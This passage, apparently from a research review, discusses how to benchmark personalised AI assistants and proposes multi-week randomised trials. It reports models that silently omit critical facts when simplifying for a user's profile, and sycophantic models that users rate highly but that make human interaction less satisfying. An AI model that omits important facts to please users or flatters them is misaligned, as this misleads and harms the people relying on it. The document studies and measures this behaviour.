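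A preference score alone would reward many of the dangerous answers for being short, and combining it with a safety score can hide the problem. Suppose a method raises its preference score from 60 to 80, while the share of answers with all the critical facts falls from 96% to 86%. The average improves by 5 points, although more than three times as many answers now omit something critical.

A benchmark should therefore report separate scores for preference, accuracy and safety on the same set of answers, with and without the user's profile. For accuracy, it should count both the answers that the profile makes wrong and those it corrects. For safety, it should report the share of answers that omit a critical fact and the share that omit one without telling the user. A stricter measure could count an answer as a success only if it follows the preference and passes the accuracy and safety checks.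 The pooled baseline needs the same checks, since tuning without user information also lowered safety in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

Separate reporting also makes it easier to see which remedies work. In a harder version of his test, where the user also seemed anxious and asked for simplicity, Cahyono told the models never to omit important facts when simplifying and to say when they had left out details. This almost eliminated silent omissions, but Gemini's answers still lacked a critical fact 58% of the time, down from 68%. Having the models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile restored more of the content in four of the five. Okite and colleagues similarly had one model answer the question and another adapt the answer to the user. For Mixtral-8x7B, this reduced the share of answers that failed on accuracy or preference from 26.1% to 18.9%.

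### Whether today's preference serves the user later

A more basic objection is that users may prefer answers now that leave them worse off later. A student might always pick the concise cheat sheet and learn less from it than from working through a problem. TutorDuel's regret metric would score every cheat sheet as a success. PRISM-X's participants rated sycophancy highly, which raises the same concern.

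Studies over several weeks suggest that first impressions can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people spent a month talking to models that acted either more or less like a companion. The more companion-like models improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, which is all a single-session test would have recorded, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions. After the month, the study found no detectable difference in emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the study could rule out all but a very small effect.

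*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a harm that occurs outside the conversation with the model. In one of its five experiments, participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, while a control group used no model. Participants with a model completed surveys after each session, each week and at the end. Ratings of the model's answers could not have shown an effect on how people felt about talking to other people.

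Both studies show that immediate appeal and later benefit can diverge, but neither compared a model fitted to the individual with a pooled one, so they don't show whether personalisation widens or narrows the gap. It could narrow it because an assistant told that a student is preparing for an exam, unlike one with no information about the user, has a reason to offer practice.

The objection does not justify letting researchers decide what is good for the user. Someone with an exam tomorrow may have good reason to want a cheat sheet, and a benchmark that penalised the assistant for providing one would replace the user's judgement with the researchers'. A better standard is the user's own goal, stated before the test begins. The student could say that she wants to pass an exam in six weeks, rate the explanations as she receives them, and then take the exam. She could also reread some of the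 answers afterwards, without knowing which model wrote them, and say which had helped. That verdict could also be wrong, because six weeks of flattery may have taught her to like it, but the assistant could not have influenced a goal she recorded before the test.

A test over weeks would need to assign people at random to a personalised model, a pooled model or no assistant, and to record:

- each person's goals and preferences at the start, and their preferences again every week, collected separately from the conversations;
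- events that might have changed what they want;
- which stored details each answer used, and any corrections by the user;
- ratings at the time and some weeks later;
- progress towards the goal, and effects on wellbeing and relationships where these are relevant;
- who stopped taking part, when and why.

The weekly record would also provide real examples of implied changes, and users would confirm whether a new job or an injury had altered what they wanted. People who dislike an assistant are more likely to drop out of the study, so an analysis of only those who finish would make the assistant look better than it was.

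Such a test would need many participants because the differences are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. For a difference of 0.1, they need about 1,570. Adjusting for each person's starting point lowers these numbers, but a benchmark still could not repeat the test for every new method. It could run the long test occasionally, on a few methods, to check whether the ones users prefer immediately also leave them better off.
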